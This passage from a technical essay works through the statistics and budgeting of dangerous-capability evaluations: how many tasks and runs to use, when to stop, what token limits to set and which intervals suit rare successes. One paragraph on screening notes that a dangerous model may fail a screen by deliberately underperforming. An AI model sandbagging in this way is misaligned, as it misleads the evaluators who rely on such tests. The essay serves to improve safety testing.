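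But the figure applies to one decision under one prior. Some tests are at least as good as others for everybody, as when one test repeats the other's tasks with more runs, but most pairs of tests have no fixed order. The trial is worth three times as much as the threat intelligence for the release decision, but a police force deciding how many investigators to hire might prefer the threat intelligence. A regulator writing one requirement for many companies and models can't rely on a ranking made for one of them.

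The log errors are also judgements, since the link between a benchmark score and p still rests on expert opinion. The four criteria are most useful earlier, when the evaluator is deciding what error to assume and a critic wants to know the reasons for that choice.

#### How much a failed screen proves

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests where failure is informative, then moving to harder ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or CyberGym. A model that can't exploit a flaw someone has pointed out is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, but success with that much help is only weak evidence of danger.

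Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous model passes the test 98% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. A pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to 21%. A failure lowers it to about 0.4%, which would often be low enough to stop testing.

This assumes that the model showed what it can do. If dangerous models failed the screen 20% of the time because of poor tools, refusals or deliberate underperformance, a failure would leave the probability that the model is dangerous at 3.6%, almost ten times higher. A screen is cheap partly because the evaluator puts little effort into eliciting the model's abilities, so she should be careful about saving money on elicitation.

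The two approaches also have different stopping points. Mougan and colleagues would continue until evaluators are sufficiently confident in their estimate of the risk, and they give this confidence extra weight because EU law includes a precautionary principle. An evaluator using EVSI stops once no evaluation they can afford is likely to change the decision, even if the estimate is still imprecise. When the estimated risk is very high, asking the provider for a more precise estimate would burden it without adding protection. The precautionary rule is easier to justify when the estimated risk is low, because an evaluator using EVSI then stops early by relying on a prior that the regulator may have good reason to distrust.

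### When results go out of date

Evaluators test a particular model, and developers soon replace it. A risk model can represent this by widening the uncertainty about p with each new release.

In the invented example, the trial reduces the standard deviation of ln p from 1.0 to 0.51. Suppose the next model changes ln p by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.7. The evaluator's uncertainty then rises to √(0.51² + 0.7²), or 0.87, which reverses most of the trial's reduction.

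She shouldn't automatically repeat the trial, though. If the mean of R is still $77 million, a repeat is worth about $15 million. It justifies its $2 million price only while the mean is between roughly $40 million and $350 million. If the first trial left the mean at $10 million, and the new model has probably not moved it much, a repeat would be worth a few thousand dollars. On a fixed schedule, such as a trial every six months, she would spend the same amount in both cases.

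#### Detection bias and lag

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models what happens when testing doesn't keep up. It places all dangers on a single scale and gives the evaluator a detection rate at each level. The evaluator's estimate of what the system can do is the most severe danger that any test has detected.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that she has missed a threshold crossing when the system is x units past the threshold is e^(−kx). At one unit past, that chance is 14% if the rate is 2 per unit and 61% if it is 0.5. Her estimate also trails the true level of danger by about 1/k, which is half a unit in the first case and two units in the second.

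In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If testing nearly stops above 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing is about 10% with the higher rate and 40% with the lower one. If the tests were moved above the threshold instead, the evaluator would badly underestimate the danger while it was rising, and might invest too little because nothing seemed to be happening.

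Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend dividing a steady budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against waiting. An evaluator who starts late has less time to build the same tests and has seen less of the trend she would use to decide what they should target.

The model assumes that one scale can order every danger and that tests never give false positives. The second assumption matters a good deal because if tests sometimes flagged dangers that weren't there, an evaluator who took the worst result from a list of tests would overestimate the danger more often as the list grew. The paper's numbers are also only illustrative. It describes real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing group, but explains that their results don't translate into detection rates. The paper supports the general advice about spreading tests, but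 it doesn't establish how many to run.

#### What a smaller budget does to detection

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds costs, using METR's data on how long a software task AI systems can complete. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps:

1. The length of task that a system can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. For each system, the chance of success falls with task length along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve whose slope stays the same throughout.
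2. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.
3. The cost of running a task doubles when its length doubles.
4. When money is short, the evaluator drops the longest tasks first.

Bova compares two ways of reading the results by how soon an evaluator using each one notices that a system can handle tasks of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. One fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, as METR does. The other adds up success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder tasks more weight.

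The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing after long delays and often missed it entirely. This is because a system gets no credit in a weighted score for tasks that nobody ran, whereas a fitted curve can be extrapolated from results on shorter tasks.

This result is encouraging for evaluators with little money, but it may be too optimistic. The simulated systems followed exactly the kind of curve that the first method fits, with a fixed slope, so extrapolation was bound to work. In the real data, the slopes varied considerably between models. Extrapolation would also fail for a system that handles hour-long tasks well but loses track over several days, and evaluators would find this out only by running the expensive tasks.

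If cost doubles whenever task length doubles, the longest tasks consume most of the money, and halving the budget removes only about the last doubling in task length. But the cost of keeping a full evaluation up to date would rise as fast as the length of tasks that systems can complete. If that length doubles every seven months, the cost would rise about 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would raise the cost about 17-fold a year.

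### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

Human trials age worst of all, because they take months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose forecasting uplift for new models from cheap benchmark scores. They define uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, and suggest a regression:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β describes how a change in that score translates into uplift. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from past trials. For a minor update, the evaluator would run only the benchmarks. She would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift exceeds a limit set in advance. This is the screening sequence again, spread over several generations of models.

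The proposal assumes that the link between benchmarks and uplift stays stable as models and users change, and that there are enough comparable trials to estimate it. There aren't enough yet. Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the regression, and doing so would be difficult because their survey of public evaluations lists only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks, and many of the studies don't report how many people took part. In Anthropic's trials of drafting a bioweapons acquisition plan, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in its system card and 1.5 in a later trial. With that much variation between two trials of one model, nine ratios are too few to estimate coefficients for several benchmarks.

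Models with high scores on written tests gave novices no significant advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial, which is also a reason to doubt that the link is strong.

Vaccaro and colleagues set standards for a related substitution, using a safe task in place of a dangerous one. In one passage, they ask that results on the safe task explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.5. In an appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. On the invented menu, a study whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with ln p would be worth $8.1 million, and one with a correlation of 0.25 would be worth $1.6 million. Either would justify the proxy's price of $200,000, but neither comes close to replacing a trial worth $19 million.

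Evaluators should spot-check a few randomly chosen models with low forecasts, as well as models with high ones. If they ran trials only when the forecast was high, they would never discover models that the regression had wrongly rated as harmless, and those mistakes are the most likely to end in harm. A trial on a low-forecast model often wouldn't be worth its cost for that model alone, because the result would rarely change the release decision. It would mainly help correct the forecasts for later models, so a government or a group of developers may have to pay for it.

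## Dividing tasks, runs and compute within one evaluation

An evaluator who has decided to test an agent on break-in tasks still has to divide the test's budget between adding tasks, running the agent more times on each task, and allowing longer runs. More tasks and more runs reduce chance variation in the score. Longer runs reduce bias, because an agent that runs out of compute halfway through a task looks less capable than it is.

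### More tasks or more runs

An agent finds some tasks easier than others, and it may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Let D be the variance of its success rate between tasks, and W the average variance within a task. For pass/fail results, W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. If the evaluator picks T tasks at random from a large pool and runs the agent r times on each, the variance of the mean score is

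D/T + W/(T × r)

Extra runs shrink only the second term, not D/T, which is there because she might have drawn easier or harder tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which may be false if several come from the same source.

If a new task costs a dollars to write and check and a run costs c dollars, the evaluation costs T(a + rc). For a fixed budget, the lowest variance comes from minimising variance times cost, in which T cancels:

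(D + W/r)(a + rc) = Da + Wc + Dcr + Wa/r

As r grows, Dcr rises and Wa/r falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs per task is therefore

r = √((W/D) × (a/c))

The agent in the invented example succeeds 60% of the time, so the total variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Suppose 0.08 of this is between tasks and 0.16 is within them. Suppose also that a new task costs $1,800 and a run costs $100. The best number of runs per task is then √((0.16/0.08) × (1,800/100)), or 6. The table shows what $120,000 would buy.

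| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 57 | 171 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.046 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 | 0.053 |

Using anywhere from 3 to 12 runs per task is nearly as good as using 6, so a rough guess at D and W is enough. The total number of runs is a poor guide to precision, since 620 runs on 31 tasks give a less precise estimate than 171 runs on 57 tasks.

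If the tasks already exist, a is close to zero, and she should run each task once before repeating any. The standard error of 0.049 calculated earlier for 100 runs is correct if every run used a different task. With ten runs on each of ten tasks, it would be 0.098.

A good split helps only modestly in this example. Going from one run per task to six is worth about $25,000 to the release decision, because most of the error still comes from translating the score into p.

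These figures treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. If the evaluator only wanted the agent's average on these 50 tasks, the D/T term would drop out and the standard error would be 0.023 instead of 0.046. Many published methods for saving runs address this smaller error. A risk model needs the larger one because attackers' targets aren't limited to the tasks in a benchmark.

### Giving more runs to the uncertain tasks

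So far every task has had the same number of runs. For a fixed set of N tasks, with nᵢ runs on task i, the variance of the mean score is

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum, and a task it passes half the time adds the most. One more run on task i reduces the sum by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)). *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that always giving the next run to the task with the largest reduction produces the best division for any budget. This makes nᵢ roughly proportional to the standard deviation, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. When runs differ in cost, the evaluator divides each standard deviation by the square root of the cost per run. If two tasks have equally variable results but one costs 100 times as much per run, it gets a tenth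 as many runs.

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on 25 tasks and 2% of the time on 25 harder ones. With 300 runs, Neyman allocation would give about nine to each easier task and three to each harder one. The variance of the mean would be 24% lower than with six runs for every task.

Neyman allocation may still be the wrong choice in a test for dangerous capabilities. It is designed to estimate an average, and it takes runs away from the tasks where a single success might be the most important result. Cutting the runs on a hard task from six to three raises the chance of never seeing the agent succeed at it from 5% to 22%.

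#### Pilots with misleading variances

The evaluator doesn't know the success rates in advance. The usual solution is to start with a short pilot that has the same number of runs on every task, then divide the remaining runs based on the variances in the pilot.

Small pilots measure variance badly. If an agent succeeds half the time at a task, two pilot runs have a 50% chance of giving the same result, in which case the estimated variance is zero. Suppose all 50 tasks are like this, so the best division is six runs each. After two pilot runs per task, about half the tasks would appear to have no variance. If each of these got the minimum of one more run, the others would get seven more. If each task's score were the average of all its runs, the mean score across tasks would have nearly twice the variance it would have under an equal division.

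A prior largely prevents this. If the evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the expected variance is 0.15 for a task with two successes and 0.20 for one with a success and a failure. The two groups would then get about 3.7 and 4.3 further runs per task on average, instead of one and seven.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, go further by using the pilot results on all the tasks to inform the estimate for each one. If the agent fails most of the benchmark, for example, two failures on a task are more likely to mean that it can't do that task. They set the size of the pilot before seeing any results. They also fix in advance how much weight the pilot gets in the final score, which prevents the uneven division from biasing the mean.

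To test the method, Shen and colleagues generated 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 questions with each of six Qwen models, then simulated smaller evaluations of 107 combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with dividing the runs equally among tasks, their method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% at 8 runs per task and 33.6% at 64. Using the raw pilot variances reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though they chose the best settings for that method after seeing the results. An evaluator who knew every success rate in advance could have reduced it by about 60%.

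A pilot also takes time, because computers sit idle while its slowest runs finish. The "speculative" part of the method starts likely follow-up runs before the pilot ends and discards any that prove unnecessary. At 8 runs per task, the method still took 11% longer than an equal division, while adding runs to the equal division until it almost matched the method's precision took only 4% longer. At 16 runs per task, the method took 3% longer and adding runs took 14% longer.

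Expensive agent tests often have five or ten runs per task, which is near or below the number at which the method starts to help. A 12.8% reduction in variance narrows the error bar by less than 7%.

#### Sampling the variances or borrowing them

Morikawa and colleagues use no separate pilot stage beyond a few initial observations. Before each new observation, their algorithm draws a variance for each group of tasks from its current posterior, then samples the group where another observation would help most if those variances were true. A group with few observations has a wide posterior, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high variance for it and samples it again.

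In a test on a dataset of online comments, the algorithm's squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal division and within about 8% of the ideal. Two-stage methods that relied on variances estimated from too little pilot data, without adjusting them, could do more than ten times worse. But the algorithm chooses runs one at a time, which is impractical if each run takes hours and the evaluator needs to run many at once. When Shen and colleagues adapted the algorithm to pass/fail benchmarks, it had a larger average error than their own method at every budget they tried.

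Another option is to estimate the variances using a cheaper model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a smaller model answer every question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers differ in meaning. They then grade the larger model on a sample from each group, sampling more heavily where the smaller model seemed less certain. This method saved an average of 22.9% of the grading budget at the same precision and reduced squared error by up to 28%.

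A poor guess about which questions are uncertain wastes money but doesn't bias this estimate, because the calculation weights each group by its true size. Liu and colleagues also limit the effect of a poor guess by adding 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. That estimate can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding.

That caution seems wise for dangerous capabilities, where the new model may be the first that can do some of the tasks. If a smaller model fails all of them, its results can't be used to predict where the new model's results will vary. Even successive frontier models can have different weaknesses. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

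### Repeats that show how precise a score is

Repeated runs can also show how far to trust a score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and an evaluator who can do only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If the five results on each task always agreed, one run per task would give exactly the right average. But the evaluator couldn't tell from one run per task that the results agreed, so she would still have to report a wide interval.

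They instead run every task once and use the other 220 runs to repeat a random selection of tasks. If the paired results rarely disagree, the missing runs probably wouldn't change the score much. The method uses the number of disagreements to calculate a limit on the error, without assuming a normal distribution. It has its stated coverage whatever the 4,400 results are, provided the evaluator chooses the runs at random before seeing any outcomes.

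Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. They also prove that skipping a few tasks can help. For example, an evaluator with a budget of 880 runs could leave out 29 tasks at random and repeat 29 others.

The guarantee covers the average of the 4,400 planned runs, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new tasks can estimate the full error from one run per task, because the spread of those results reflects both D and W. The gains are greatest when an agent's results on a task rarely change between runs. An agent that succeeds about half the time on many tasks would produce many disagreements, and the interval would stay wide.

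### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

All these methods fix the total number of runs in advance. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool for deciding during the evaluation whether more runs are worth having. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. The tool calculates credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability (97% by default), given the prior and the data.

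The tool decides when to stop runs at two levels. For each task, it estimates the agent's success rate from repeated runs and stops repeating the task once the interval around that estimate is narrow enough. For a group of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark, it combines the tasks in a statistical model that pulls estimates based on few runs towards the group average. When the group's interval is narrow enough, the tool cancels all the group's remaining runs.

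Either level can stop under one of two rules. The precision rule applies when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 0.05 means the estimate is within about 2.5 percentage points. Under the stabilisation rule, the tool fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops if they are barely shrinking.

A long series of failures produces a narrow interval even if the agent would occasionally succeed. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

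#### Savings of 57% to 97%

Pilditch tested optstop with pass/fail scores, ratings from 0 to 10 and continuous scores, each at low, middle and high performance. The tests used public benchmarks, including MATH, WritingBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each planned evaluation had about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. Pilditch completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so that the shortened results could be compared directly with the full ones.

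Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. Its scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and never by more than 0.022. It would have saved 59% to 84% of runs on pass/fail tests and at least 93% on tests with continuous scores, which carry more information per run. Pilditch therefore recommends graded scores where they suit the task. Someone evaluating an agent could record how many steps of an attack it completed, although partial progress may not mean much if the last step is the hard one.

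These percentages depend on how many runs the evaluator planned. Pilditch also averaged the same number of runs in random order without any stopping rule, and the pass/fail and continuous scores were within 0.017 of the full results. Two thousand runs were more than these benchmarks needed. With optstop, an evaluator can discover this during the evaluation.

In a smaller test with 100 tasks and five runs each, optstop saved 46% and 52% of the runs on two pass/fail benchmarks. It might save none on an agent test. In the invented evaluation with 50 tasks and six runs each, the 97% interval for the average on those tasks would still be about 0.10 wide after all 300 runs. Narrowing it to 0.05 would take around 1,200 runs. For a single task, even six successes in six runs would leave an interval about 0.35 wide.

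The evaluator could accept an interval width of 0.20 and stop after about 75 runs. An interval that wide would be enough to tell whether the agent exceeds a 50% threshold if the estimate were 90%, but not if it were 55%. Optstop can't distinguish these cases because it uses only precision to decide when to stop.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that designs with fewer runs may save less, but that cutting even a few long, expensive runs can save a lot of money. This works only if the runs haven't started. In one live test, the evaluation ended 12 runs after the stopping point in an earlier trial, mainly because other runs were already in progress. An evaluator who starts 100 agent runs at once may have none left to cancel when the first results arrive.

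#### How far to trust the stopping point

The intervals can be too narrow, and when they are, a tool that stops at a target width will stop too soon. In a simulation with 20 to 100 tasks and ten runs each, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Part of the problem may be that the group estimate averages the success rates of the tasks in the test, so its interval doesn't fully include the uncertainty from choosing those tasks. If D were 0.08, 200 tasks would leave a standard error of 0.02 for tasks in general, even with unlimited runs. That alone would make a 97% interval 0.09 wide, above the 0.05 target.

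The safeguard for rare successes also never took effect in the main tests, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data in which the agent succeeded in 0.65% of runs. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The default limit is 1%, so the default settings might have let the evaluation stop at 120 runs with the 2.7% estimate.

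Evaluators can look for these problems without new runs, because optstop can also analyse a finished evaluation. A team with old results from agent tests could find out how many runs optstop would have saved and whether it would have missed anything. AISI's published tests don't show this for agents.

### Compute per run

No stopping rule can correct for runs that are too short. If an agent almost never succeeds within its token limit, its results hardly vary, and the interval becomes narrow around a score that is too low.

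In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) distinguish random error in a score from systematic shifts caused by the task's wording, the settings and the context. A token limit is one such setting, and it usually lowers the score.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow. Older models gained less. AISI and the security company Irregular ran the tests, with limits of up to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

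Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

#### Fewer, longer runs

Those figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token limit between 2 million and 50 million, that cost is proportional to the limit, and that the evaluator wants the success rate at 50 million. The total error combines the bias from using a lower limit with the standard error, treating the runs as independent.

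| Token limit | Success rate | Runs for $1,000 | Total error | Runs for $100 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 5% | 2,500 | 0.250 | 250 | 0.250 |
| 12.5M | 19% | 400 | 0.109 | 40 | 0.124 |
| 25M | 25% | 200 | 0.062 | 20 | 0.110 |
| 50M | 30% | 100 | 0.046 | 10 | 0.145 |

With $1,000, she should buy 100 of the longest runs. The 2,500 short runs would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but their average would be 25 points too low. With only $100, 20 runs at half the limit are better than ten at the full limit, because the average of ten runs varies so much by chance. A developer who is more worried about missing a dangerous capability than about raising a false alarm might still prefer the ten long runs, because the bias from shorter runs always makes the model look less capable than it is.

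Long runs also show how the agent would have done with a lower token limit, provided it doesn't adjust its pace to the limit. The log of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens shows whether the agent had succeeded by 2 million or 10 million, so one set of long runs gives the success rate at every limit up to 50 million. Short runs can't show what would have happened later. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for the worst case, in which every decisive event comes at the end of a run and unfinished runs reveal nothing about the final score.

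An attacker might prefer many short attempts to one long one. Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of success in each run on every task, it would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts at a task. If it always succeeded on 5% of the tasks and never on the others, repeating wouldn't help. The average score is 5% in both cases, so evaluators can distinguish them only by repeating runs on the same tasks.

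Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this figure is high when the limit is too low for any success, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. But an average over many tasks can be misleading, so the evaluator should calculate the figure separately for the hardest ones. In the example above, a success costs about $8 at 2 million tokens and $33 at 50 million, which favours the short runs even if they never solve the hardest tasks.

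#### Setting the limit

A uniform token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most relevant to serious harm. AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. On one of AISI's simulated networks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator could set higher limits for longer tasks and offset the extra compute by running short tasks fewer times.

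Keeping the same token limit from year to year makes results easier to compare, but newer models gain more from extra compute, so an old limit could make a new model look only slightly more capable than the last one when the real gap is large. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in the length of cyber task they can handle is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

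The best token limit varies by subject. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks. The evidence on cyber tasks is stronger, but AISI says its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

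AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the token limit rises. Before paying for repeat runs, an evaluator can do a simple version of this by running a few of the longest tasks at several times the planned limit. If the agent solves no additional tasks, she can keep the planned limit and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. If it is still solving new ones near the higher limit, the score is only a lower bound, and she should report the token limit with it.

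## Rare outcomes and the failure of ordinary error bars

Evaluators often care most about things a model does rarely, and a test may record no successes. Suppose the agent in the invented example attempts a harder set of break-in tasks in 100 independent runs and fails every time. Its estimated success rate is 0, so the standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, and the normal 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. An evaluator who took this interval literally would be certain, after only 100 runs, that the agent could never succeed.

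With one success in 100, the estimate is 1% and the standard error is just under one percentage point. The normal interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, although a success rate cannot be negative.

These oddities are signs that the interval is unreliable when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of producing no successes, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. The interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. If the true rate is 0.1%, it does so less than 10% of the time.

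### The rule of three

The evaluator can get a sensible upper bound by asking which success rates would make 100 failures surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 runs, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

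p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without a success, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a success. At $100 a run, those runs would cost $3 million, more than the budget for the hypothetical menu of measurements. If one run succeeded, she would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. The calculation also assumes that the agent was trying to succeed and had enough tokens to finish.

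Whether she needs such a strict bound depends on the decision. The developer in the invented example would restrict the model if p, the chance that a real attack succeeds, were above 4.3%. If each run reproduced a whole attack on a defended target, which is a generous assumption, the test would measure p directly. Combined with the evaluator's prior, 100 runs without a success would then lower the mean of p from 3.3% to about 1% and the expected yearly harm from $77 million to about $22 million. Restricting the model would cost $100 million, far more than that, so further runs would be hard to justify. If the average damage were 100 times greater, the threshold for p would be 0.043%, and the evaluator would need about 7,000 runs without a success to bring the upper bound below that threshold.

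### A guarantee too weak to use

The normal approximation improves as the number of runs grows, and the Berry-Esseen theorem limits how wrong it can be for a given number. If F is the true cumulative distribution of the standardised average and Φ is that of the bell curve, then at every point x

|F(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × ρ / (σ³ × √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single result, ρ is the average cubed distance of a result from the mean, and C is a constant no greater than 0.47. For pass/fail results, ρ/σ³ equals (p² + (1 − p)²)/√(p(1 − p)).

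With 100 runs and a true rate of 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the bell curve's cumulative probabilities are within 46 percentage points of the true ones. The largest actual gap is about 24 points. A 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail, so a 46-point bound is useless for judging coverage. The bound is too loose even for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, where it allows an error of 5 points although the normal interval's actual coverage is 94.8%.

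When p is small, the limit is roughly 0.47/√(np), where np is the expected number of successes. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 2,200 expected successes, or 22 million runs at a success rate of 1 in 10,000. The theorem also uses the true standard deviation. The evaluator has to estimate it from the data, which is why the interval from 0 to 0 arises.

### Intervals for small counts

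The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard error differently. For each possible true rate θ, it uses the standard error that θ would imply, and it includes θ if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

(observed rate − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

With no successes, this simplifies to θ ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 3.7% for 100 runs.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. Whatever the true rate, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

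If a Bayesian evaluator considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, her posterior after s successes in n runs is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. Her 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of that distribution.

| Method | 0 successes in 100 | 1 success in 100 | 60 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
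| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 50.2% to 69.1% |

All four methods agree closely at 60 successes. At zero successes, the upper ends exceed the 2.95% calculated earlier because these are two-sided intervals, which leave only 2.5% above the upper end instead of 5%.

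When a model fails all 100 attempts, the beta interval starts at 0.025%. It therefore excludes a true rate of 1 in 10,000, even though a model with that rate would usually fail all 100. This flaw matters for dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator who has seen no successes should use a one-sided interval, which here runs from 0 to 2.9%.

The prior also matters much more when successes are rare. The earlier prior, worth ten runs with two successes, changed the estimate by only a few percentage points when the test produced 60 successes. When the test produces none, the same prior raises the one-sided upper bound from 2.9% to 4.3%, which is right at the developer's threshold. An optimist whose prior was worth 1,000 failures would get an upper bound of less than 0.3%, almost entirely because of the prior. Both evaluators should also report the bound under a uniform prior, so that readers can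 see how much of the result comes from the test.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and measured each method's coverage.

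Normal intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially in the smallest tests. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also did badly, as expected for rare outcomes, because resampling 100 failures produces only failures. Wilson and beta intervals had about the right coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some models' normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

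The main experiment favoured the beta method because the true rates were drawn from a uniform distribution, which was also the method's prior. When the two match, Bayesian intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average. In a fairer test, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from distributions centred on about 17%, 50% or 83%. The beta intervals were then too wide in small tests, but they improved quickly with more data.

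Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but in their title they advise against it below "a few hundred datapoints". They give no exact cutoff because the size needed depends on the context. For rare outcomes, even thousands of runs can be too few. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 runs include no success, so the normal interval's coverage can't exceed 39%. Their average coverage of 92.5% largely hides this problem because only about one in a hundred of their simulated rates was below 1%. Evaluators should check the number of successes and failures before choosing a method, or use the Wilson interval every time, since it costs nothing extra.

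### A trial with nine successes

Human trials can have the same problem and cost far more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 uplift trial with 153 novices. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet.

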